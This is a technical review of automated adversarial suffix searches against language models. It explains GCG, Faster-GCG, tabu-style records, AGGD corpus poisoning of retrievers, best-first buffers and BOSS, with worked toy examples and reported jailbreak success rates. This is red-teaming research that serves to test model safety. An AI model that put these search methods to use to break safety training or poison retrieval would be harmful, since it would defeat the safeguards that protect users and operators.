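# Using rejected candidates to guide adversarial search against language models

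## How the search works and what a rejected candidate reveals

An adversarial search against a language model is an automated procedure for finding an input that makes the model produce a particular output. The search starts from some text, tries many small changes to it, measures how close each changed version brings the model to the desired output, keeps one version and repeats from there. Security researchers use such searches to test whether a model's safety training withstands hostile inputs. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) lists other uses in auditing, studying model internals and recovering the prompt behind a generated image.

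Most of the computation in such a search goes into versions that it throws away. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known procedure, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). At each step in the paper's experiments, GCG proposed and scored 512 modified inputs, called candidates, and kept one as the starting point for the next step. The other 511 were rejected candidates. Scoring each one took a run of the model and produced a measurement, which GCG ignores. The question is whether a search can use those measurements to propose better candidates, and when doing so works better than ignoring them.

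### Tokens, the suffix and the loss

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often one token, while a rare word splits into several. In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues put the vocabulary of models like Llama at about 32,000 tokens. Newer models have more. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) count about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Google's Gemma. These tokens include word fragments in many scripts, pieces of code, emoji and variations of white space.

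The search may change only a short run of tokens, called the suffix, which usually follows a fixed prompt. Zou and colleagues used a 20-token suffix. Each change normally replaces one token with another at a single position.

To compare two suffixes the search needs a number. GCG gets it by fixing a target text and measuring how probable the model makes that text. Suppose the prompt asks for a soup recipe and the target is the opening of a fairy tale. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of the whole target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it. The token-forcing loss is the negative logarithm of that product. For a prompt x, a suffix s and a target with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_H:

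L(s) = −log p(t₁ | x, s) − log p(t₂ | x, s, t₁) − … − log p(t_H | x, s, t₁, …, t_{H−1})

If a target has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the target's probability is 0.05 and its loss, in natural logarithms, is about 3.0. A loss of 5.0 corresponds to a probability of about 0.007. A lower loss is better for the search, and a drop of two units makes the target roughly seven times as likely.

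This loss only approximates the searcher's goal. Zou and colleagues set just the beginning of an answer as the target because they expected a model that starts an answer in a certain way to continue in the same way. They did not target one complete answer because many different answers would serve equally well. When they optimised a suffix on four open models and tested it on models not used in the search, the success rate on the new models rose during the first half of the run and then began to fall, while the loss on the original four levelled off. So a candidate with a higher loss is not necessarily worse for the searcher's goal, and every method that learns from rejections has this weakness.

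The usual way to minimise a loss in machine learning is gradient descent, which computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest and moves the input a little that way. This works on images because a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prompts have evil twins* that it does not work on text, because a prompt is a string of discrete tokens with nothing between one token and the next. One can move a token's internal vector a small distance, but the nearest real token is then usually the original one. Zou and colleagues tested two methods that take this continuous approach, PEZ and GBDA, on making a model output an exact string, and neither succeeded once.

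Trying every possible suffix is infeasible, because 20 positions and 32,000 tokens allow about 10⁹⁰ of them. Even replacing a single token in one suffix gives about 640,000 options, and measuring each takes a forward pass (a run of the model from input to output).

### One step of GCG

GCG uses the gradient with respect to tokens to decide which substitutions are worth measuring. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) explains how to compute this gradient even though a model normally looks up a token's vector by its row number in a table, an operation that can't be differentiated. The same vector results from multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. This multiplication can be differentiated, so a single backward pass, which runs the calculation in reverse, yields a derivative for every token in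 the vocabulary at every position of the suffix.

Let g(i, v) be the number for token v at position i. If the current token at position i is u, replacing it with v changes the loss by an estimated g(i, v) − g(i, u). For example, if g(i, u) is 0.2 and g(i, v) is −0.6, the loss should fall by about 0.8. Since g(i, u) is the same for every replacement at that position, sorting the tokens by g(i, v) alone ranks them.

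The idea predates GCG by six years. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used it to fool a classifier that sorted news stories by topic, swapping single characters. One forward and one backward pass gave an estimate for every possible swap, instead of querying the classifier for each one. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the idea for harmless probing of language models, searching for trigger words that would bring out what a model already knew. It got one model to judge the sentiment of film reviews with 91% accuracy without retraining. AutoPrompt takes one trigger position, uses the gradient to shortlist the most promising tokens for it, measures each of them exactly and keeps the best. GCG makes what Zou and colleagues call a seemingly minor change, spreading its measurements over all positions instead of choosing one beforehand. With the same number of measurements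 per step, GCG got Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, to output an exact target string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat the figures were 57% and 3%.

Each GCG step starts by computing the gradient of the loss at the current suffix. For each of the 20 positions, the search uses the gradient to shortlist the 256 tokens with the largest predicted drop in loss, which gives 5,120 possible substitutions. It then draws 512 substitutions, each time picking a position and then a token from that position's shortlist, both uniformly at random. It runs each of the 512 resulting candidates through the model to compute its exact loss. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the suffix for the next step.

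The search uses the gradient only to shortlist candidate substitutions, then chooses among them by measured loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore replaces the gradient with a prediction that takes less compute and need not be exact. The search tests candidates in large batches because the gradient is a poor guide to which one will work best. It describes the effect of a tiny move towards another token, while a substitution makes the whole move. In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found almost no agreement between the gradient's ranking of shortlisted tokens and their ranking by measured loss.

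GCG takes the best candidate in the batch without comparing it with the current suffix. If all 512 candidates are worse, the search still moves to one of them. Some later versions add the comparison. *The Safety Operator* (2026), which uses GCG to tune tokens that follow a safety instruction, accepts the best candidate only when it improves on the current suffix.

GCG also carries nothing over from the candidates it rejects. A run of 500 steps makes 256,000 loss measurements, 255,500 of them on rejected candidates, and uses those losses only to identify the candidate with the lowest loss at each step. The next batch depends only on the current suffix, so two runs that reach the same suffix draw their next candidates with the same probabilities, whatever each has measured before.

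### A search over sixteen pairs

A small invented example shows how this can go wrong. The vocabulary has four tokens, a, b, c and d, and the suffix has two positions, so there are 16 possible suffixes. These are their losses:

| First token | Second token a | Second token b | Second token c | Second token d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5.0 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| b | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| c | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
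| d | 5.8 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

The search starts at (a,a), which has a loss of 5.0. There are only six single substitutions, three at each position, so the search scores all six at every step without a shortlist or a random draw.

| Step | Current pair | Candidates, lowest loss first | Next pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a,a) 5.0 | (a,c) 4.4, (c,a) 4.7, (a,d) 5.2, (b,a) 5.5, (a,b) 5.6, (d,a) 5.8 | (a,c) |
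| 2 | (a,c) 4.4 | (c,c) 4.1, (b,c) 4.9, (a,a) 5.0, (d,c) 5.0, (a,d) 5.2, (a,b) 5.6 | (c,c) |
| 3 | (c,c) 4.1 | (a,c) 4.4, (c,a) 4.7, (c,d) 4.8, (b,c) 4.9, (d,c) 5.0, (c,b) 5.3 | (a,c) |

Step 3 moves the search from (c,c) to (a,c), raising the loss from 4.1 to 4.4. The best substitution from (a,c) again leads to (c,c), so the search alternates between these two pairs for as long as it runs. The first three steps make 18 measurements on 12 different pairs, and later steps only repeat earlier measurements. The search never scores (b,b), (b,d), (d,b) or (d,d). Of all the pairs in the table, (b,b) has the lowest loss, 3.0, and makes the target about three times as likely as (c,c) does.

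The search misses (b,b) because single substitutions can reach it only through a pair with one b, and adding that first b raises the loss. From (a,a), b in the first position raises the loss to 5.5, and b in the second raises it to 5.6. Every substitution that adds b to (a,c) or (c,c) also raises the loss.

Accepting only improvements, as *The Safety Operator* does, would end the cycle but leave the search stuck at (c,c). Random batches help more. If the search drew only two of the six candidates at (a,a), the better one would contain a b in three of the fifteen possible batches, and (b,b) would then be one substitution away. GCG can take that route because it moves to a worse suffix when the batch contains nothing better. This happens less often with larger batches, which nearly always contain a better candidate than the one with a b.

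Real suffixes are longer and offer many more substitutions that might escape a poor region, but a search can still get stuck in one. Cardoso and colleagues used GCG for a harmless purpose, to find short texts that strongly activate a single internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They repeated the search several times from the same starting text. The median gap between the best and worst results was 0.20, on a scale where 1 is the strongest activation that ordinary text produces. They attributed the gap to local minima, which are suffixes that no single substitution improves, like (c,c) in the table. Their batches held 32 candidates, so chance affected the path more than it would with 512.

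### What a rejection contains

The first step of the toy search rejects five candidates: (c,a), (a,d), (b,a), (a,b) and (d,a). Each rejection carries four kinds of information, and methods differ in how many they use.

The simplest thing to learn from a rejected candidate is that the search has already tried that exact sequence. A list of tried sequences is enough to record this, without their loss values. The information is certain but very narrow, because knowing that (b,a) has been scored gives no information about (b,c).

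A rejection also shows that the candidate was worse than the winner, but it may still be better than the starting point. For example, (c,a), at 4.7, improves on (a,a) and would have become the current pair if (a,c) had not been in the batch. A method that counts all five rejected candidates as failures treats (c,a) the same as (d,a), which came last.

Rank distinguishes these two. The rejected candidates, in order, are (c,a), (a,d), (b,a), (a,b) and (d,a), so a search that needs a second choice can take the first of them. Rank does not show how much the losses differ. (c,a) and (a,d) are adjacent in the ranking, as are (b,a) and (a,b), but the first pair differs in loss by 0.5 and the second by only 0.1.

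The measured losses include that distance and are the richest of the four kinds of information. A search can use them to estimate how much each substitution helped or hurt, and to fit a model that predicts losses it has not yet measured. GCG already computes these losses, and storing them adds almost no overhead.

Recorded losses can become outdated because they depend on the prompts used to measure them. Zou and colleagues also built a version of GCG that looks for one suffix to serve many prompts. It starts with one prompt and adds the next only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. The loss is summed over the current prompts, so a loss of 4.0 before a prompt is added is not comparable with a loss of 4.0 afterwards. *The Safety Operator* draws a fresh sample of queries at every search step, so even losses from consecutive steps are not measured on the same sample. In both cases, the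 record of which sequences were tried remains accurate, but a candidate that came last on one set of prompts may do well on another.

Negative feedback here means any use of rejected candidates that changes what the search proposes next. (In control engineering, the term means a mechanism that steadies a system by counteracting its deviations.) GCG draws its next candidate s′ from a distribution q(s′ | s), where s is the current suffix. A search with negative feedback draws from q(s′ | s, R), where R is some record of the rejected candidates. Choosing the candidate with the lowest loss in a batch does not count, because the losses of the rejected candidates have no further effect on the next batch once that choice is made. Refusing to score (a,b) a second time would count, as would going back to (c,a) when the search stalls or drawing d less often after its poor result.

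Drawing d less often applies a measurement of one sequence to others that the search has not scored. A candidate differs from the current suffix by one substitution, but the measured change in loss holds only for the tokens that surrounded that substitution at the time. The same substitution may change the loss differently among other tokens. Ebrahimi and colleagues accounted for this in 2017. When they scored a series of character swaps, they recomputed the gradient after every swap, and they kept several partial solutions at once to find swaps that work well together.

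It is harder to say how strongly tokens in real suffixes depend on one another. *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) used GCG to build nonsensical 20-token prompts that make a model reproduce a given sentence, usually a harmless one from Wikipedia, news headlines or office email. Removing a single token cut the success rate of these prompts sharply, to below 20%. This doesn't prove that the tokens interact, because removing one also shifts those after it, and one wrong word in the output is enough to spoil an exact match. Shuffling is a cleaner test because it keeps all the tokens and changes only their order. Melamed and colleagues shuffled similar garbled prompts and found that the damage depended on the model family. In the families where shuffling does harm, a token's value must depend partly on its position or on the tokens around it.

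The toy table contains both cases. From (a,a), putting c first lowers the loss by 0.3 and putting c second lowers it by 0.6. Adding both changes to the loss at (a,a) correctly predicts 4.1 for (c,c). Putting b first or second raises the loss by 0.5 or 0.6, so the same method predicts 6.1 for (b,b), higher than any loss in the table, but the true value is 3.0. Avoiding b after the first step would be consistent with everything the search had measured, but it would keep the search from finding (b,b), the pair with the lowest loss.

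## Keeping a record of what has been tried

The simplest use of rejected candidates is to avoid scoring them again. Faster-GCG, which Li and colleagues published in 2024 and rewrote in 2026, does this with a visited record, a list of every sequence scored so far. As in GCG, the search computes the gradient and draws a position and a token to substitute there. If the resulting sequence is already in the record, the search discards it and draws again, until it has a full batch of unscored sequences. It then runs the batch through the model, moves to the candidate with the lowest loss and adds the whole batch to the record. Because this includes the chosen candidate, the search can never return to a suffix it has left.

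In the notation used earlier, GCG draws a candidate s′ with probability q(s′ | s). Let R be the set of recorded sequences and q(R | s) the total probability that GCG would give them. Redrawing changes the probabilities to:

q(s′ | s, R) = q(s′ | s) / (1 − q(R | s)) if s′ is not in R, and 0 if it is

Ruling out the sequences already scored raises the probability of every unscored candidate by the same factor, so a candidate that was twice as likely as another still is. The record therefore doesn't help choose among the remaining candidates.

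The record takes up little memory. For a GCG run of 256,000 evaluations, with 20 tokens per suffix and four bytes per token, it fills about 20 megabytes. Battiti and Brunato (2005), in *Reactive Search*, describe how to keep lookup time about the same as the record grows by using a hash, a short number computed from the sequence and used to locate it in memory. A program can save more memory by storing only the hash, but two different sequences occasionally share one, and the search would then skip a sequence that it had never scored. In Battiti and Brunato's experience, a small rate of such errors made no statistically significant difference to the search.

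### The toy search with a record

Six of the toy search's first 18 evaluations repeated earlier ones. A seventh was of the starting pair, (a,a), whose loss the search already had. If the search keeps a record that includes the starting pair, it skips all seven evaluations and its path changes from step 3 onwards.

| Step | Current pair | Already scored, so skipped | New candidates, lowest loss first | Next pair |
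|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a,a) 5.0 | none | (a,c) 4.4, (c,a) 4.7, (a,d) 5.2, (b,a) 5.5, (a,b) 5.6, (d,a) 5.8 | (a,c) |
| 2 | (a,c) 4.4 | (a,a), (a,b), (a,d) | (c,c) 4.1, (b,c) 4.9, (d,c) 5.0 | (c,c) |
| 3 | (c,c) 4.1 | (a,c), (b,c), (d,c), (c,a) | (c,d) 4.8, (c,b) 5.3 | (c,d) |
| 4 | (c,d) 4.8 | (a,d), (c,a), (c,b), (c,c) | (b,d) 5.1, (d,d) 5.4 | (b,d) |
| 5 | (b,d) 5.1 | (a,d), (c,d), (d,d), (b,a), (b,c) | (b,b) 3.0 | (b,b) |

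At step 3 the search can no longer go back to (a,c), so it has to accept a rise in loss from 4.1 to 4.8 and then to 5.1. From (b,d), the only unscored pair it can reach is (b,b), which is the best in the table.

The search escapes the cycle this way, but inefficiently. It finds (b,b) on the 14th evaluation after the starting pair, when only (d,b) of the 16 pairs is still unscored. Scoring the other pairs in random order would have found (b,b) after eight evaluations on average. The search also has to save its best result separately, because the record forces it to keep moving. Its next step would be from (b,b) to (d,b), which scores 4.9 and would have no unscored neighbours.

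A search over real suffixes can't escape by eliminating neighbours in this way, because each suffix has about 640,000 of them. Even if the search is barred from returning to suffixes it has already tried, it can spend thousands of steps on new ones that closely resemble them. Battiti and Brunato call a similar problem "chaotic trapping", in which a search stays within a small part of the space without settling into a fixed cycle.

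### How often GCG repeats itself

Li and colleagues counted the repeats by adding a record to GCG and checking every candidate against it, without letting the record affect the search. Across five test cases, an average of 5.9% of candidates were already in the record. The runs were small, with 100 steps, 64 candidates per step and a shortlist of 32 tokens per position, so the rate in a full-sized run may differ.

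Even 5.9% is more than one might expect from a search that keeps moving to new suffixes. Two suffixes that differ at one position share only the neighbours that change that position again. With 20 positions, about one draw in 20 changes the same position as the last step. The previous batch would have covered only about a tenth of the shortlist for that position, so overlap between consecutive steps should account for roughly half a percent of draws. The 5.9% figure suggests that GCG often returns to suffixes it has left, or keeps changing the same few positions.

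Saving 6% of the evaluations would be a small gain, about the same as running GCG for six more steps in every hundred. Any larger benefit from the record would have to come from changing where the search goes.

### Why concentrated sampling needs a record

Faster-GCG makes two other changes to GCG, both of which affect which substitutions the search tries. One is a penalty on tokens whose embeddings are far from the current token's, because the gradient is least reliable for large moves.

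To test whether this improves the ranking, Li and colleagues ran a search on a suffix of a single token. At every tenth step they took the 64 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, measured the true loss of each and ranked them again by that loss. This gave 640 pairs of ranks over 100 steps. They compared the two rankings using the concordance correlation coefficient:

ρ = 2σ_xy / (σ_x² + σ_y² + (μ_x − μ_y)²)

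Here μ_x and μ_y are the means of the two sets of ranks, σ_x² and σ_y² are their variances, and σ_xy is their covariance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no agreement, and −1 means a reversed order. The gradient alone scored 0.044, and adding the distance penalty raised the score to 0.285. This agreement is still weak, and a one-token suffix leaves out any interaction between tokens, but the result is some reason to favour the tokens at the top of the list during the search.

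The second change follows from that reason. The 2026 version of Faster-GCG favors higher-ranked tokens when it samples from each shortlist, instead of drawing uniformly, and a temperature setting controls how strongly it favors them. The 2024 version used greedy sampling, which takes the best-ranked substitutions first.

Concentrating the draws makes repeats more likely. If a search visits the same suffix twice, the chance that a given draw from the first visit matches a given draw from the second is the sum of the candidates' squared probabilities. For uniform draws from GCG's 5,120 substitutions, that chance is 1 in 5,120. If ten of the substitutions share half of the probability equally, it is about 1 in 40. With purely greedy sampling, the search would score the same batch on both visits, choose the same winner and enter a cycle. The toy search does this because it scores every neighbour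 each time.

The results on Llama-2-7B-chat fit this explanation. Li and colleagues compared these versions in 2026:

| Search | Average loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.350 | 58.2% |
| Distance penalty and sharper sampling, no record | 0.563 | 42.2% |
| Distance penalty, sharper sampling and record | 0.268 | 66.0% |

Without the record, the two changes to the sampling made the search worse than GCG. Adding the record raised the success rate by 23.8 percentage points, far more than would be expected from saving 6% of the evaluations. This is probably because the better ranking helps only if the search can't keep returning to the same highly ranked candidates.

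The 2024 experiments showed the same pattern, although they used a different loss function and three people judged the model's answers by majority vote. The full method succeeded in 34% of cases. Removing the record cut this to 14%, the largest drop from removing any one of the four changes. Removing greedy sampling but keeping the record gave 26%. The 2024 and 2026 success rates are not comparable, partly because Llama-2 ran with its default safety instructions in 2024 and with no system prompt in 2026.

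Neither set of results includes a test of GCG with only a record added. The experiments therefore show that the record matters a great deal to a search with concentrated sampling, but not how much it would help GCG as first published. GCG samples candidates more evenly and repeats them less often, so the benefit could be much smaller.

The overall gain from Faster-GCG is also modest on most models. Across the five models Li and colleagues tested in 2026, the average success rate rose from 65.8% to 69.5%. Llama-2 improved most, by 7.8 points, while two of the other four improved by only 0.8 points, which is less than one of the benchmark's 100 requests. The 23.8-point gap between the versions with and without the record is much harder to attribute to chance.

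A permanent record suits these tests because they searched for a separate suffix for each request. In the multi-prompt version of GCG, it would make sense to clear the record whenever the search adds a prompt, so that the search can retry sequences it rejected on the earlier prompts.

### Tabu search

Search methods that avoid retracing their steps are much older than language models. *Tabu Search* (Glover, 1989) set out a general method for problems such as scheduling, where a search improves a solution through small changes and gets stuck when no single change helps. Tabu search always makes the best change available, even if it makes the solution worse. To avoid immediately undoing that change, it keeps a list of forbidden moves, usually the reversals of the last t moves. Each ban lasts for t steps, called the tenure.

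If the tenure t is too short, the search falls back into a cycle, and if it is too long, the search has to pass up good moves. Glover reported that in practice a stable range of values avoided cycles and gave good solutions, though he had no theory to explain why. If the bans cover every available move, the search lifts the oldest ban first.

A tabu list stores moves that the search has made, while Faster-GCG's record consists mostly of candidates that it rejected. *The Reactive Tabu Search* describes a "strict" version that forbids repeated configurations. If such a version banned only the pairs that the toy search had occupied, it would go from (c,c) to (c,a), at 4.7, instead of to (c,d), at 4.8. It would then continue through (c,d) and (b,d) to (b,b). Faster-GCG cannot move to (c,a), because (c,a) entered the record when it lost to (a,c) in the first step. Since Faster-GCG never scores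 a rejected candidate again, it cannot use one as a later starting point.

Most tabu searches ban moves instead of whole solutions. This takes less memory, and the bans also apply to solutions the search has not yet seen. A simple version for strings freezes each position for a few steps after changing it, but freezing positions does not rule out cycles. Suppose the toy search freezes each position for one step. It goes from (a,a) to (a,c) and (c,c) as before. It then has to change the second token, and the best option is (c,a). Next it has to change the first token, and the best option is (a,a), where it started. The freeze has lengthened the cycle from two pairs to four. A longer freeze would not help, because with only two positions it would soon forbid every move.

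Battiti and Brunato deal with this by combining both kinds of memory. Their search bans recent moves and also stores every configuration it has visited, without forbidding those configurations. When one recurs, the search lengthens the ban on moves, and when repeats become rare, it shortens the ban. If too many configurations keep recurring, the search takes a series of random steps to escape. Chinea (2007), in *A Reactive Tabu Search Algorithm for Stimuli Generation in Psycholinguistics*, adapted this method to build meaningless words from syllables for psychology experiments. The problem resembles a small suffix search, with words of two to four syllables drawn from about 4,000 syllables in Spanish.

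A short list of bans can be enough. *Finding Increasingly Large Extremal Graphs with AlphaZero and Tabu Search* (Mehrabian, Anand and colleagues, 2023) looked for networks with as many links as possible but no loops of three or four links. Each move added or removed one link. Banning changes to recently changed links made the search slightly faster than banning recently visited networks, and a list of five links worked best. A network of 100 nodes has 4,950 possible links, so five bans leave almost every move open. The result may not carry over to suffixes, because freezing a link rules out only one change, while freezing a token's position rules out about 32,000.

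### Banning a token and banning a sequence

A search over suffixes could ban individual tokens as well as whole sequences. After the first step of the toy search, (b,a) and (a,b) have the second- and third-highest losses of the six candidates. The visited record excludes only these two of the seven pairs that contain b, while a ban on the token b would exclude all seven, including (b,b).

If that ban is permanent, the search goes from (c,c) to (c,d) and then to (d,d), where it runs out of moves. By then it has scored all nine pairs that don't contain b, and its best result is still 4.1. If the ban lasts only for steps 2 and 3, the search reaches (b,b) at step 5, as it does with the visited record alone. If the ban lasts one step longer, the search goes through (d,d) and (d,b) and reaches (b,b) at step 6. Making b less likely instead of forbidding it would also keep (b,b) reachable.

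Tabu searches often have rules, called aspiration criteria, that allow exceptions to their bans. *New Small Regular Graphs of Given Girth* (Exoo, Jooken and colleagues, 2026) uses a common one in another search for networks without short loops. The search may make a forbidden move if the result is better than anything it has found so far. This would not help the toy search get past a permanent ban on b. The exception would allow a move to (b,b), but the search first has to reach a pair with one b, and all six of those have losses of 4.9 or more. None beats the search's current best of 4.1, or its previous best of 4.4, so the exception never applies.

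The rule also takes more compute in a search against a language model. To find out whether a forbidden candidate qualifies, the search has to measure its loss, which requires the model run that the ban was meant to avoid.

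## Returning to runners-up and changing course after a failed step

The visited record stops a search from scoring the same sequence twice, but it also prevents the search from returning to a rejected candidate that was nearly selected. Other methods keep these runners-up and continue from them later. A simpler approach keeps no candidates and uses only the failure of a whole step as a signal to search elsewhere.

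### Moving down the list after a failed step

GCG always moves to the best candidate in the batch, so it doesn't distinguish a failed step from a successful one. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) describes a search, AGGD, that moves only if the best candidate beats the current text. Otherwise, it keeps the current text and scores a different set of candidates.

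The method is designed to attack dense retrievers, which find documents by meaning instead of by shared words. A dense retriever turns the query and every passage into vectors, then returns the passages whose vectors have the largest dot product with the query's. The attacker adds one passage to the collection and wants it to be retrieved for as many queries as possible. The loss is the negative of the passage's average similarity to a set of training queries. The search works much as it does for an adversarial suffix, using the gradient to shortlist token substitutions.

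The comparison is with HotFlip, which researchers have adapted from classifiers to passages. At each step, this version picks one position at random, measures the loss for the 150 tokens that the gradient ranks highest there, and makes the best substitution if it lowers the loss. It keeps no record of failed positions. In a two-token passage, if the first position has just failed, the next step has a 50% chance of picking it again and repeating the same measurements. Once both positions have failed, every remaining step repeats earlier measurements.

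AGGD spreads the same 150 measurements over all 30 positions of the passage, testing five tokens at each. If none of them lowers the loss, the next step tests the tokens ranked sixth to tenth at every position, then the eleventh to fifteenth, and so on. Once a substitution lowers the loss, the search applies it, computes a new gradient and starts again with the top five.

In the toy search, suppose the gradient at (a,a) ranks d first, b second and c third for both positions, and each tier contains one token per position. The first tier gives (d,a) at 5.8 and (a,d) at 5.2, both worse than the current 5.0. The second tier gives (b,a) and (a,b), which are also worse. The third includes (a,c) at 4.4, so the search moves there. A search that tried only the first tier would have stayed at (a,a).

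The rule can't escape from (c,c), where every tier fails. In a real search, even trying every tier to discover this would take too long. A vocabulary of 32,500 tokens has 6,500 tiers, while Su and colleagues ran their searches for 2,000 steps. The rule also ignores how badly a tier failed, so it treats a tier that barely failed the same as one that greatly increased the loss.

Su and colleagues compared the two searches on five retrievers and two collections of questions, with four runs of each. They counted a success when the added passage ranked in the top 20 of about 10,000 for a query that the search had not used. AGGD did better in nine of the ten comparisons, but the gain was large only on the ANCE retriever, where success rose from 65.7% to 80.9% on one collection and from 76.2% to 93.6% on the other. On the other four retrievers, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to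 a gain of 5.0, often less than the variation between runs.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from the second tier. AGGD also differs from HotFlip in searching all positions at once, as GCG does, and the paper doesn't test the two changes separately. Its other evidence points to the search over all positions. For 400 randomly sampled passages, Su and colleagues compared the first set of candidates each method would choose, before any step had failed. AGGD's set contained the best candidate more than 85% of the time, and HotFlip's less than 13%.

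Two searches that make the same number of measurements can also take different amounts of time. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) cut HotFlip's running time from four hours per passage to 15 minutes on the same hardware. A comparison by time could therefore depend heavily on which version of HotFlip it used.

### Keeping runners-up in a buffer

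After a failed step, AGGD tries different substitutions on the same text. Best-first search can also switch to a different text. It keeps a buffer of candidates that it has scored but whose neighbours it has not yet scored. At each step, it takes the candidate with the lowest loss from the buffer and scores its neighbours, even if it passed over that candidate many steps earlier.

Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, describe a search of this kind for models that outsiders can query but not inspect. Because the search can't use the target's gradient, it makes random substitutions, ranks the resulting candidates by their loss on a smaller local model, and measures only the most promising ones on the target. In the main experiment, on a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, it generated 8,192 candidates per step and measured 32. It kept a buffer of 128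 sequences with their losses. A newly measured candidate replaces the sequence with the highest loss in the buffer if its own loss is no higher.

GCG would discard the second-best of those 32 candidates at the end of the step. Best-first search keeps it in the buffer and expands it once it has expanded everything with a lower loss, unless better candidates push it out first. In the toy search, with a buffer of three pairs and a visited record to prevent repeats, this gives:

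| Step | Pair expanded | New candidates | Buffer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a,a) 5.0 | (a,c) 4.4, (c,a) 4.7, (a,d) 5.2, (b,a) 5.5, (a,b) 5.6, (d,a) 5.8 | (a,c), (c,a), (a,d) |
| 2 | (a,c) 4.4 | (c,c) 4.1, (b,c) 4.9, (d,c) 5.0 | (c,c), (c,a), (b,c) |
| 3 | (c,c) 4.1 | (c,d) 4.8, (c,b) 5.3 | (c,a), (c,d), (b,c) |
| 4 | (c,a) 4.7 | none | (c,d), (b,c) |
| 5 | (c,d) 4.8 | (b,d) 5.1, (d,d) 5.4 | (b,c), (b,d), (d,d) |
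| 6 | (b,c) 4.9 | (b,b) 3.0 | (b,b), (b,d), (d,d) |

At step 4 the search returns to (c,a), the runner-up from step 1, and finds nothing new. At step 6 it returns to (b,c), which lost to (c,c) at step 2, and this leads to (b,b). The search takes 14 measurements, the same as with the visited record alone. With a buffer of one pair, it would follow the same path that the visited record produced.

The paper by Hayase and colleagues is inconsistent about when the search expands a runner-up. In the text, the buffer holds "unexplored" sequences, so a sequence should leave once the search has expanded it, but the pseudocode never removes it. The best sequence therefore stays at the top, and the search expands it again at every step, with new random neighbours, until it finds a better one. A runner-up already in the buffer can never overtake it, so the search never expands runners-up. In the toy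 example, the pseudocode version would stay at (c,c) indefinitely, like a search that keeps only its best pair.

Hayase and colleagues introduced the buffer mainly to save money. The token-forcing loss is summed over the target tokens, and no token can lower the total. If the worst sequence in the buffer has a loss of 5.2 and the first two target tokens of a new candidate already add up to 5.5, the search can stop measuring that candidate. They found that stopping early cut the total cost by about 30%. A larger buffer usually saves less, because its worst sequence has a higher loss. Stopping early also gives only a lower bound on the candidate's loss, which is less useful to a method that learns from the exact value.

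The full search reached its target on 86% of 574 strings, for at most 20 cents each. The paper doesn't compare buffers of different sizes, so we can tell little from this result about the value of keeping runners-up. The starting text clearly mattered, because the search succeeded on only two of the first 20 strings when Hayase and colleagues started from random text.

Another idea in the same paper, using rejected candidates to choose a position, has better evidence. The search first tries one random substitution at each position, then uses the step's remaining measurements on the position where the loss fell most. On Vicuna-7B, a version that still used gradients needed about half as many loss measurements as GCG to reach the same success rate. But the method can misjudge a position because it tests only one token there. From (a,a), trying (c,a) and (a,d) would favour the first position,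 although the best substitution, (a,c), is in the second.

A buffer sorted by loss can also keep the wrong candidates. *AmpleGCG* (2024) examined the candidates that GCG scored during a run on one randomly chosen request. At each step, many candidates with higher losses changed the model's answer, while some with low losses failed to. These failures often had a high loss on the first target token and low losses on the rest, so the model began with a refusal despite the low total. Lower-loss candidates were still more likely to succeed. These results are a good reason to keep runners-up, but also to choose among them by something other than total loss.

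### Several short runs instead of one long run

Best-first search expands one sequence at a time, while beam search advances several together. As Cardoso and colleagues describe it, a beam search holds a fixed number of prompts, generates several candidates from each and keeps the candidates with the lowest losses for the next step. It therefore expands runners-up at every step, even when the leader is still improving.

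Keeping runners-up can require many more queries. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) compared search methods that fool text classifiers by replacing words. In one of its comparisons, keeping eight candidates instead of one raised the success rate from 39.5% to 42.7%, while the number of queries rose from 810 to 5,546. With another source of replacement words, the success rate rose from 93.2% to 95.6%, and the search used more than five times as many queries.

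*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces BOSS, which replaces one run of 500 steps with ten runs of 30 steps. All ten start from the same suffix and differ only in their random draws. BOSS selects four of the ten end points, continues each for 50 steps, and chooses its final suffix from the ten original end points and the four new ones. The total is still 500 steps, with 128 candidates at each. Like GCG, BOSS discards the rejected candidates within each run, so the runners-up it returns to are whole runs that it might otherwise have abandoned.

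The selection rule matters because BOSS looks for one suffix that works on many requests. For each suffix, it first counts how many of the 20 training requests have a loss below a threshold, then passes over suffixes whose count is too far below the best. Suppose one suffix has losses of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 4.5 on four requests, and another has a loss of 1.6 on all four. The first has the lower average, 1.5, but only three of its losses are below a threshold of 2.0, so BOSS may pass over it.

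BOSS ranks the remaining suffixes by a score:

S = 0.45 × (average loss) + 0.20 × (average loss on the hardest half of the requests)

It rescales both averages to run from 0 to 1 across the suffixes being compared, and a lower score is better. If fewer than four suffixes pass the first test, it fills the remaining places with the lowest-scoring suffixes that failed.

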